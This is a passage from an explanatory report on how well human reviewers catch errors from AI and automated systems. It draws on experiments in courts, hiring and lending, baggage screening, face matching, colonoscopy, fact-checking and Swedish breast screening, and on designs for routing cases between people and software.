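| Should block the judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 35 | 17 |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Needs an amended complaint | 44 | 38 | 39 | 50 | 29 |

For the most serious defects, such as a debt that is too old to sue over, the assistant helped students catch one more case out of 11, but they still missed two. Most of the improvement in that row comes from students rejecting fewer valid claims. This benefits the companies that brought them, but a person who wrongly loses a case can have money taken from their wages. The assistant did much more for people whose creditors had asked for too much money, although 18 cases are too few for much confidence.

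The unaided students were far stricter than the court. The researchers sampled 92 cases in which a company had requested a default judgment. The court had granted all of them, but the researchers found that six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. A checklist and six more minutes per case might therefore help the court as much as the AI would, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court's own staff, who are more experienced than the students but have much less time.

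### Recruiters and lenders who ignored good advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found enough under-reliance to make automation bias seem minor by comparison. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times.

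The applicants were 528 real people who had completed two tasks. In one, they added numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The recruiters earned more if the applicant they hired had solved more sums, and the lenders earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

About a third of the participants chose applicants without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so users of the generic AI could see when a woman lost marks because of her gender.

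Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, wrote in a summary that human overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

This cost them money. Lenders with the generic AI earned an average of 110 points from each borrower and would have earned 120 by always following it. Recruiters with the same AI hired people who solved 60 sums when they could have hired people who solved 65. Participants with an AI did no better than those without one. Those without one did no better than they would have by choosing at random. The AI's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants.

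This slight influence still changed who got picked. Participants without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI male participants began to favour men. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not stop German participants from preferring Germans.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. Warning these participants only about automation bias would not have addressed this problem.

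How much participants said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it, so asking them would also have revealed little. In later interviews, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

One good reason not to judge these professionals too harshly is that, like the Michigan staff with their averaged wages, they had no extra information that could have made an override a good idea. They knew six facts about each applicant, all of which the fair AI either used or deliberately ignored, and they had never seen anyone perform the task. Real recruiters can read a CV and talk to the applicant, but the experiment does not show whether they would use that information well.

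### Why explanations help in some experiments and do harm in others

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Explanations can do either, which may be why the research on them seems contradictory.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answers were wrong. It also cites research in which people kept rejecting correct AI predictions despite the explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw only an AI's overall advice, while others also saw an explanation, separate advice for each type of data the AI had used, or both. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the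 overall advice, and in 66.9% when they saw both additions.

The overall score rose modestly because participants agreed with the AI more often, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. The published figures imply that the AI was right in 75% of cases, and that across all the versions people overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. With the fullest version, they followed about ten more of every 100 correct recommendations than with the plainest, and caught about eight fewer of every 100 wrong ones. This raised the overall score because the AI gave three times as much correct advice as wrong advice.

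The reviewers' overall accuracy goes up, but they catch a smaller share of errors. That trade-off could suit an organisation whose reviewers reject too much good advice, but it would be a bad one for an organisation that employs them to stop a few serious errors.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five other experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. Worledge and colleagues interpret earlier research similarly. They say explanations that hint at how the AI reasoned tend to increase over-reliance, while those that point to evidence a person can check tend to reduce it. They designed their assistant accordingly.

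The effort of checking seems to explain most of the differences between these results. A case file in Los Angeles has about 55 pages. If the assistant quotes the sentence that gives the date of the last payment, a student can open that page and read it in seconds. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) likewise found that AI hints helped when they narrowed a long text down to one thing to verify. By contrast, a recruiter who learns that an applicant lost marks for a low interview score has a reason to agree or disagree with the advice, but no quick way to check how many sums that person can do.

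A reviewer may also be convinced by a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the AI reached its answer. Worledge and colleagues cite research which found that the reasons language models give do not necessarily match their actual reasoning.

Quoted evidence can still mislead a reviewer, because it shows only what the AI found. If the assistant quotes one document with the debtor's address and misses another that contradicts it, a student who checks the quotation will find it accurate and move on. There is a faint hint of this in the results, where unaided students caught 13 of the 19 cases with a defective address and students with the assistant caught 12. Both groups caught three of the six cases in which the company had not properly shown that it owned the debt, a requirement that takes more reasoning than searching to check. The cases are too few to prove anything, but a court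 using such a tool would be wise to have someone read a few files in full.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to discount AI advice even when it is better than their own judgment, while novices tend to follow even poor advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept the AI's advice could therefore improve experts' decisions and worsen novices'. If an organisation tests one on senior staff and finds that it helps, it may still make new recruits' decisions worse.

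### Confidence, warnings and pay

None of the four experiments tested whether showing reviewers how certain the AI is about each case helps them. Schlicker and colleagues recommend trying this. If the AI's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases it rates 90% certain, reviewers could spend most of their time on the less certain cases.

The heart-sound experiment shows how this could go wrong. Participants were given a figure of 96% from published research on a similar system. It described how well an AI had performed in the past and gave no information about the recordings in front of them. Confidence ratings for individual cases could fail in the same way, since a system that has broken down may report the same confidence as before. Even a correct average is hard to use. People in the experiment described earlier knew that a decision aid was 80% or 90% reliable,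 yet they still did worse than the aid alone.

There is also little evidence that warnings help. Gaudeul and colleagues told users of the generic AI plainly that it could lead them to discriminate, but those users still followed it as much as other people followed the fair AI.

A warning about a specific case can be much more useful. In some tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people looked for signs of deceptive behaviour. When the AI flagged something they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless, they looked again and consistently reached the right answer. Practising with a system that sometimes fails, as airport baggage screeners do in training, may also help more than being told that failures are possible.

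Paying people for good decisions in the hiring and lending experiment did not ensure that they made them. Everyone earned more for choosing better applicants, so there was no group without this incentive to compare them with, and they might have done even worse without it. Pay may have achieved little because participants found out how their applicants had performed only after making all their choices, if at all, so they could not learn whether their own instincts or the AI's grades were the better guide.

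### Judging first and letting someone else settle disagreements

Beyond the heart-sound experiment, the evidence is mixed on cognitive forcing, which includes techniques such as asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks where people make a single decision. It also reports that three forcing techniques did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The techniques worked especially badly for participants who do not enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several techniques in AI-assisted writing and found few clear differences in over-reliance.

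One problem with judging first is that the same person can then give in. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an arrangement that prevents this. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. When there are two possible answers and everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of this arrangement is

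**h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h**

where h is the accuracy of each person and a is the accuracy of the AI. The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. Subtracting h gives the gain over one person working alone, which simplifies to h × (1 − h) × (2a − 1). The arrangement therefore beats a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

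The table shows what this would mean for doctors who are right about 80% of recordings and use an AI that fails in the same steps as the one in the experiment.

| AI's accuracy | One doctor alone | Second doctor settles disagreements | Disagreements per 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 93% | 26 |
| 60% | 80% | 83% | 44 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50 |
| 0% | 80% | 64% | 80 |

With a good AI, the arrangement does better than the doctor or the AI alone, and a second doctor has to look at only about a quarter of the recordings. The real figures would probably be lower, because difficult recordings are difficult for everyone and two doctors will often make the same mistake. An extremely accurate AI would do better without the doctors. If the AI is right 96% of the time, the arrangement is right only about 95% of the time. The Greek teachers' response to the AI label suggests not telling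 the second doctor which answer came from the AI.

The arrangement gives poor results once the AI has failed completely, but the last column shows how a hospital could detect the decline long before that. As the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, disagreements rise from 26 to 44 in every 100 recordings. A doctor who hears ten recordings at each stage would see about three disagreements and then about four, and could easily miss the change. A hospital that pools all its doctors' answers would see it within a few hundred recordings, probably sooner. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect such failures. To detect them this way, the hospital has to record each doctor's answer before showing the AI's, so judging first may be worth the extra time even if it doesn't improve the doctor's own decision.

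## Airport baggage screeners: selecting, training and testing reviewers

A hospital that pools its doctors' answers can discover that its AI has failed, but it may still not know which doctors are good at catching errors. Airports try to find this out about their baggage screeners. They use tests to select applicants, then train them on X-ray images and certify them. Once the screeners are working, airports keep measuring their performance by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of passengers' bags.

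A screener usually searches an X-ray image directly instead of checking a computer's verdict, so the hit rate, the share of weapons a screener finds, is not strictly a catch rate. The work is still very similar to a reviewer's, because nearly every bag is harmless and a screener who misses a real weapon will probably never hear about it.

### Choosing and training screeners

Many objects look very different on an X-ray. A knife seen end-on is a short dark line, and a laptop can hide whatever lies under it. Applicants haven't yet learned what a detonator looks like, so the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, an aptitude test, uses guns and knives, whose shapes everybody knows. It makes them harder to recognise by rotating them, covering them with other objects or filling the bag with clutter.

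More general tests may also help. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 volunteers took tests of visual memory, sustained attention and the ability to ignore distractions, then searched for rare targets. Together with a few other measures, such as introversion, these tests accounted for more than half of the differences in how well people searched. Better searchers also took longer to give up. The volunteers were not screeners, and a formula fitted to one group usually predicts less well for new applicants. But such tests cost little compared with training someone who will never be good at the job.

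In screener training, a program shows an image, the trainee decides whether the bag is safe, and the program immediately reveals the answer. It starts with clear views, moves on to rotated or half-hidden items as the trainee improves, and repeats the kinds of item the trainee misses. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that screeners need this training at the start and regularly afterwards, and international regulations require both. Doing the job is apparently not enough to keep the skill, probably because screeners rarely see real weapons.

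Training can cover only the weapons that somebody has thought of. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices instead learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless items, and could then search simulated bags effectively by looking for whatever did not fit. Nobody seems to have tried this with reviewers of AI decisions, though it could suit them, since an organisation can collect plenty of correct decisions but can't list every mistake the system might make.

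European screeners must also meet standards set by their national aviation authority. One standardised test, the X-Ray Competency Assessment Test, measures how well they read images of cabin baggage. Researchers used it in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* to check that four groups of 20 certified screeners were equally skilled before comparing ways of displaying bags. Screeners' skill can't be compared this way from their ordinary work, because one may have had easier bags to check than another.

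### Planting weapons in real bags

Airports measure screeners' performance on the job with threat image projection. The system stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs, and inserts one of them into about 1–4% of the images of passengers' bags. The screener decides as usual. A message then reveals that the weapon was fictional, and the system records whether the screener found it. These planted errors also give screeners practice, and feedback that they would otherwise almost never get.

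Measuring one screener this way takes a lot of bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, analysed a large set of records from a European airport and found that a screener's results became reasonably reliable after about 100 fictional weapons. If the system adds a fictional weapon to 2% of images, a screener has to inspect 5,000 bags to see 100 of them. A benefits officer who reviews 40 files a day would need 125 working days to review that many files. Even then, a screener who finds 80 of the 100 weapons could have a true hit rate from about 71% to 87%. The results are therefore precise enough to identify a screener who is struggling, but not to rank those in the middle.

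The planted images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, about a third of the images looked unrealistic, so a screener could have learned to spot fakes rather than weapons. To check for this, Buser compared screeners' records on the planted images with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The comparison suggests that performance on the planted images can be a valid measure of how well screeners find real weapons.

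A hit rate alone can mislead a manager, because a screener can raise it by flagging more bags. Buser recommends a measure from signal detection theory that also uses false alarms:

**dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]**

H is the hit rate and F is the share of harmless bags that the screener flags. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The value of s is about 0.6, because bags with weapons vary more than harmless bags in how suspicious they look. Suppose one screener finds 90% of weapons and flags 20% of harmless bags, while another finds 80% and flags 5%. Their scores are 2.17 and 2.22, so they are almost equally able, but the first flags bags more readily. A manager who saw only the hit rates might send the second screener for retraining.

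Airports could also use these records to decide how long screeners work at a stretch. EU rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little evidence from baggage screening supported this limit. Buser reports a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour in a room away from the checkpoint. Their hit rate fell over the session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Buser suggests airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Pace may matter more than session length for reviewers with long queues.

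### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the **low-prevalence effect**. People who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to report one.

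Professionals have the same problem. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms under fictitious names to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Half showed cancer. The mammograms were spread over nine months, so cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

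The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the study session, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had only become more reluctant to raise an alarm, with dₐ unchanged, a drop from 27% to 20% would have meant missing about 15% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. They may also have searched less thoroughly there, though the two settings differed in other ways and the sample included only 50 cancers.

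Reluctance to flag rare events may be reasonable. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 30 have cancer. With the clinic's error rates, radiologists would find 21 of the cancers. With the error rates from the study session, they would find about 26 but raise about 700 more false alarms, or 130 for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call a healthy woman back.

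Reviewers of a system that is wrong once in 300 decisions are in much the same position as the radiologists in the clinic. They will probably do much better on a test where half the decisions are wrong than they do at work. An organisation that wants to know their real catch rate should plant errors in the normal queue and keep them rare.

Reviewers may also miss kinds of error that they rarely see. In the smartphone game *Airport Scanner*, players look for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who correct misspelled names all day may similarly miss a rare wrong decision that would make someone lose their home. If the planted errors are also mostly misspelled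 names, the measured catch rate won't show this.

### Attempts to make rare targets easier to find

The obvious remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. People found more of the rare targets only when the researchers interrupted the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

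Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained American airport officers, according to *Trained airport checkpoint screeners miss rare targets* (2013), a press release from ARVO, an association of vision researchers. The officers searched three sets of bags with rare targets, then a burst of bags with common targets and feedback, and then another set with rare targets. They did better on the last set than on the first three. Since all of them had the burst, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

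Threat image projection also makes targets more common, but perhaps not common enough. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, which is within the range that airports use. To raise prevalence to 50%, an airport would have to put a fictional weapon in every second bag. Planting errors at a practical rate is probably more useful for measuring reviewers than for keeping them alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead readers to detect more cancers than having two people read each case.

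### Screeners and automatic detection

Some airports now use software that marks possible explosives, and other security services have tested programs that look for a wider range of prohibited items. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 X-ray images, using an expert's second judgment as the standard. These results can be used to calculate what would have happened if security staff had combined the inspectors' decisions with the model's.

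| Who decides to flag an image | Prohibited items caught, out of 8,627 | Harmless images flagged, out of 25,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 7,787 (90%) | 1,224 (5%) |
| Model alone | 8,288 (96%) | 4,952 (20%) |
| Either of them | 8,627 (100%) | 5,697 (23%) |
| Only both together | 7,448 (86%) | 479 (2%) |

The 100% is misleading, because the data have no category for items that both missed. All the catch rates in the table may therefore be too high. About a quarter of the images contained a prohibited item, so the inspectors had much more practice at finding such items than airport screeners do.

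If the inspectors had reviewed the model's decisions and always imposed their own view, the total number of wrong decisions would have fallen from 5,291 to 2,064, but the number of missed items would have risen from 339 to 840. If they had looked only at the images the model flagged, and cleared those they thought harmless, that number would have risen to 1,179. A security service that cares most about missed weapons might let inspectors add flags freely but require a bag search before they remove one.

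Combining screeners with software also works better when the two make different mistakes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* explains that guns and knives have well-defined shapes that suit automatic recognition, while homemade bombs vary widely and can look like ordinary electronics. If screeners and software struggle with the same bombs, the second check will be least effective against the items that are most dangerous to miss.

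### Matching faces from a computer's list

Passport officers do work that is closer to reviewing AI. Face recognition software compares an applicant's photo with a database and lists the people who look most similar. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant, who may be trying to get a second passport under another name.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists of possible matches from such software a day made errors on about half the lists in a test, and did no better than untrained students. The system's accuracy in practice is therefore roughly half the software's own score. If the software puts the right person on the list 90% of the time, officers will identify that person only about 45% of the time. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than the officers and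 students, though this might reflect their selection, their longer training or both.

Comparing one photo with the person standing at the counter is easier, but still difficult. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers accepted 14% of photos that showed somebody else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was not related to training or years on the job. Baggage screeners improve through practice with feedback on their mistakes. A passport officer who accepts an impostor usually doesn't find out, which may be why experience doesn't help.

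Passport officers' scores on face-matching tests range from near chance to near perfect, according to *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*. This is a strong argument for selecting officers by test score. Suppose 1,000 impostors apply, and the average officer accepts 14% of them while the best quarter accept 5%. Giving the job to the best quarter would reduce successful impostors from 140 to 50. The actual gain would be somewhat smaller, because some people score well on a test by luck. The office would also need enough good officers to do all the work.

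Short courses appear to achieve much less. Alice Towler and colleagues tested professional face-comparison courses in 2019 and found that those lasting up to half a day did not make people more accurate. Simple instructions about which facial features to compare can help, as the title of *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* indicates. Time pressure and long sessions can make people worse at recognising impostors, according to experiments cited in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*.

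### Practice on a system's failures

There is much less research on training people to review AI than on training baggage screeners. In the most relevant experiment, from 2008, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but they still did not check everything they needed to.

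The airport programs suggest that an organisation could build on this by collecting its system's real mistakes, mixing them with correct decisions, and telling trainees after each case whether they were right. It would have to keep adding new mistakes, because an updated model may make quite different errors. It would also need to measure how often trainees override correct decisions, since those who see many failures may simply become suspicious of everything.

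Knowing a system's specific weaknesses is probably more useful than knowing its overall accuracy, which did not help people much in the experiments with decision aids. In a letter about AI in colonoscopy, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest that training include modules on serrated polyps, a type of growth that AI seems to help less with. A doctor who knows this can search for those polyps instead of waiting for the software to mark them.

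### Whether doctors lose their skill

Even well-trained reviewers may get worse if the AI does most of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after they began using AI.

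In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less attentively when it was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

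The study has serious weaknesses, many of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled in the second period, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might also find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

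The results on days with AI add to these doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, more than on days without AI but less than the 28.4% before the software arrived. Something other than lost skill, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection on all days, though the drop to 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so it is unclear whether they missed more of the dangerous growths.

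A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but that last figure was not clearly different from the first once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

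These results do not necessarily contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their figures for experienced doctors are also consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a third study, in which 53 doctors worked both with and without AI for three years and their unaided detection rates did not decline. Some of them may have been improving anyway, which could have hidden a small loss.

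The evidence for lost skill is therefore weak, but the precautions are fairly easy to take. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the word "deskilling". They argue that doctors who no longer have to search every frame can attend to other things, such as inspecting the whole bowel. They still recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and want hospitals to measure performance with and without it separately. A hospital can then notice a drop in unaided performance before the software fails.

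### Judgments without an answer key

Threat image projection works because the software inserts the image of the gun and records where it is. The researchers who planted mammograms had biopsies to confirm the cancers. A fraud investigator deciding whether somebody meant to deceive, or a moderator deciding whether a joke is hateful, has no such answer to check against. An organisation could ask several experts to judge each test case and keep only those on which they agree, but these would mostly be the easy ones, and reviewers could score very well on them and still be poor at the difficult cases. If the organisation uses one senior manager's opinion as the answer instead, reviewers will learn from the feedback to agree with the manager.

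Rarity may also have the opposite effect on such judgments. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts people's tendency to miss rare targets in visual search with their tendency to count more things as targets when clear examples become rare. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purple dots blue, and others who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject proposals they would previously have accepted.

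Reviewers of a system that is rarely wrong may therefore miss more of its clear factual errors while also objecting to more of its reasonable judgments. An organisation can check for the second problem without agreeing on the right answers, by giving reviewers some of the same files a few months later, with the names changed, and seeing whether they have become stricter.

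## Fact-checking and breast screening: choosing which cases people see

An agency whose software makes thousands of decisions a day usually can't have a person review each one, and it may not want to, since reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. It needs a routing rule to choose which cases people see. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) derives such a rule and tests it on people who check facts online. The August 2026 revision also estimates what happens when the AI gets much better.

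### When a person should decide

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, had rated the probability that each statement was true. To calibrate these ratings, the researchers sorted the statements into 200 groups by raw rating and replaced each rating with the share of true statements in its group. As a result, about 70% of the statements with a calibrated rating x of 0.7 were true.

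If the software decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below 0.5. It is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees the rating x classifies the statement correctly. A case should go to a person if

**V(x) > max{x, 1 − x}**

Suppose 1,000 statements are rated 0.57. The software labels them all true and gets 570 right. The experiment suggests that people who see this rating would get 640 right, so these statements should go to people. Suppose another 1,000 statements are rated 0.24. The software labels them all false and gets 760 right, while people would get about 730 right. Sending these to people would add about 30 errors.

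A person who always followed the rating would be right as often as the software, so V(x) can fall below the software's accuracy only if people depart from the rating when they shouldn't. If people always weighed the evidence correctly, the rule would never favour the software, and the only reason to automate would be to save their time.

V(x) already reflects people's knowledge, effort and mistrust of the AI, so the agency can use the formula without knowing why people succeed or fail. The formula does assume that only the probability in the AI's message affects how well people do. People who see 0.57 must do equally well whether it is the exact rating of one statement or the average of a mixed batch. Under this assumption, the researchers could measure V(x) once and predict the accuracy of designs they had not tried.

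### Five ways to divide the work

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans from an online panel each judged 30 statements with the AI's rating on the screen. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone at 73.3%.

These averages combine easy and hard cases, which had very different results. When the AI's rating was 0.5, the AI did no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When its rating was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI.

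In September 2024, the researchers used these results to set up five designs and tested them on about 2,000 new participants.

| Design | Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, rating shown | Software below 0.33 and above 0.69, otherwise a person who sees the rating | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Routing, rating hidden | Software below about 0.4 and above about 0.68, otherwise a person who sees only the average for such cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
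| Three-level rating | A person, who sees a low, middle or high probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Exact rating | A person, who sees the AI's rating | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No rating | A person, who knows only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Sending only selected statements to people, with the rating shown, beat the software alone by 1.6 percentage points. Having people judge every statement with the AI's help was one percentage point worse than the software alone. An organisation that had people judge every statement because it sounds safer would have paid for reviewers and got more errors.

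Showing people the rating made almost no difference once the routing was in place. The two routing designs differ by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People received only the statements the AI was unsure about, and a rating of 0.55 gives them little information. When people judged every statement, seeing the rating helped a good deal, and showing it as one of three levels was as useful as showing the exact number.

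Routing improved accuracy but took a lot of human time. Participants spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as zero seconds, or 5.6 hours per 1,000 statements. This produced 16 more correct answers per 1,000, so each additional correct answer took about 21 minutes. An agency that cares about labour costs should therefore require V(x) to exceed the software's accuracy by a margin that depends on the cost of a review and the harm an error does.

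The predictions were furthest off for people who saw no rating, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. This slightly violates their assumption, but it did not change which designs performed best.

### Why people lost to a confident AI

The participants trusted themselves too much. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues modeled how people combined their own evidence with the AI's rating. They estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how they used the AI's rating would raise it by only 0.1.

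People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the rating was 0.5. This did little harm overall. The harm was greatest for statements rated below 0.25, where seeing the rating made people's own evidence noticeably less reliable.

A campaign to build trust in the AI probably wouldn't have helped these participants much. Showing them how often they were wrong when they felt certain might have worked better, although they saw the right answer after every statement and remained overconfident.

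### What happens when the AI improves

Because GPT-4o is now an old model, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models in mid-2026, rate 5,000 of the statements. They combined Sol's ratings with the V(x) they had measured in 2024 instead of recruiting new participants. The table shows the accuracy they predict for the same 5,000 statements.

| AI | Software alone | People judge everything, rating shown | Routing, rating shown | Share sent to people |
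|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people still receive about one statement in seven but raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They make roughly 40 checks for each extra right answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. Most of the statements that Sol passes on have ratings close to 0.33 or 0.69, where a person is barely better than the software. Having people judge everything would now add 34 errors per 1,000 statements.

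Even this small gain may be an overestimate. GPT-4o could not search the web, so when its confidence was low, a participant could often look up information it lacked. If Sol's confidence is still low after a web search, a person who runs the same search may not find the answer either, and V(0.5) could be well below 62%.

Some of the doubtful statements may have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database was wrong or the statement was ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, which leaves people even less to correct. Professional fact-checkers might still add more than members of an online panel, so an organisation would need to measure V(x) for its own staff.

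### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans need two readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readings or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

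The AI gave each scan in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were told to display only after reading the scan without them. The AI flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

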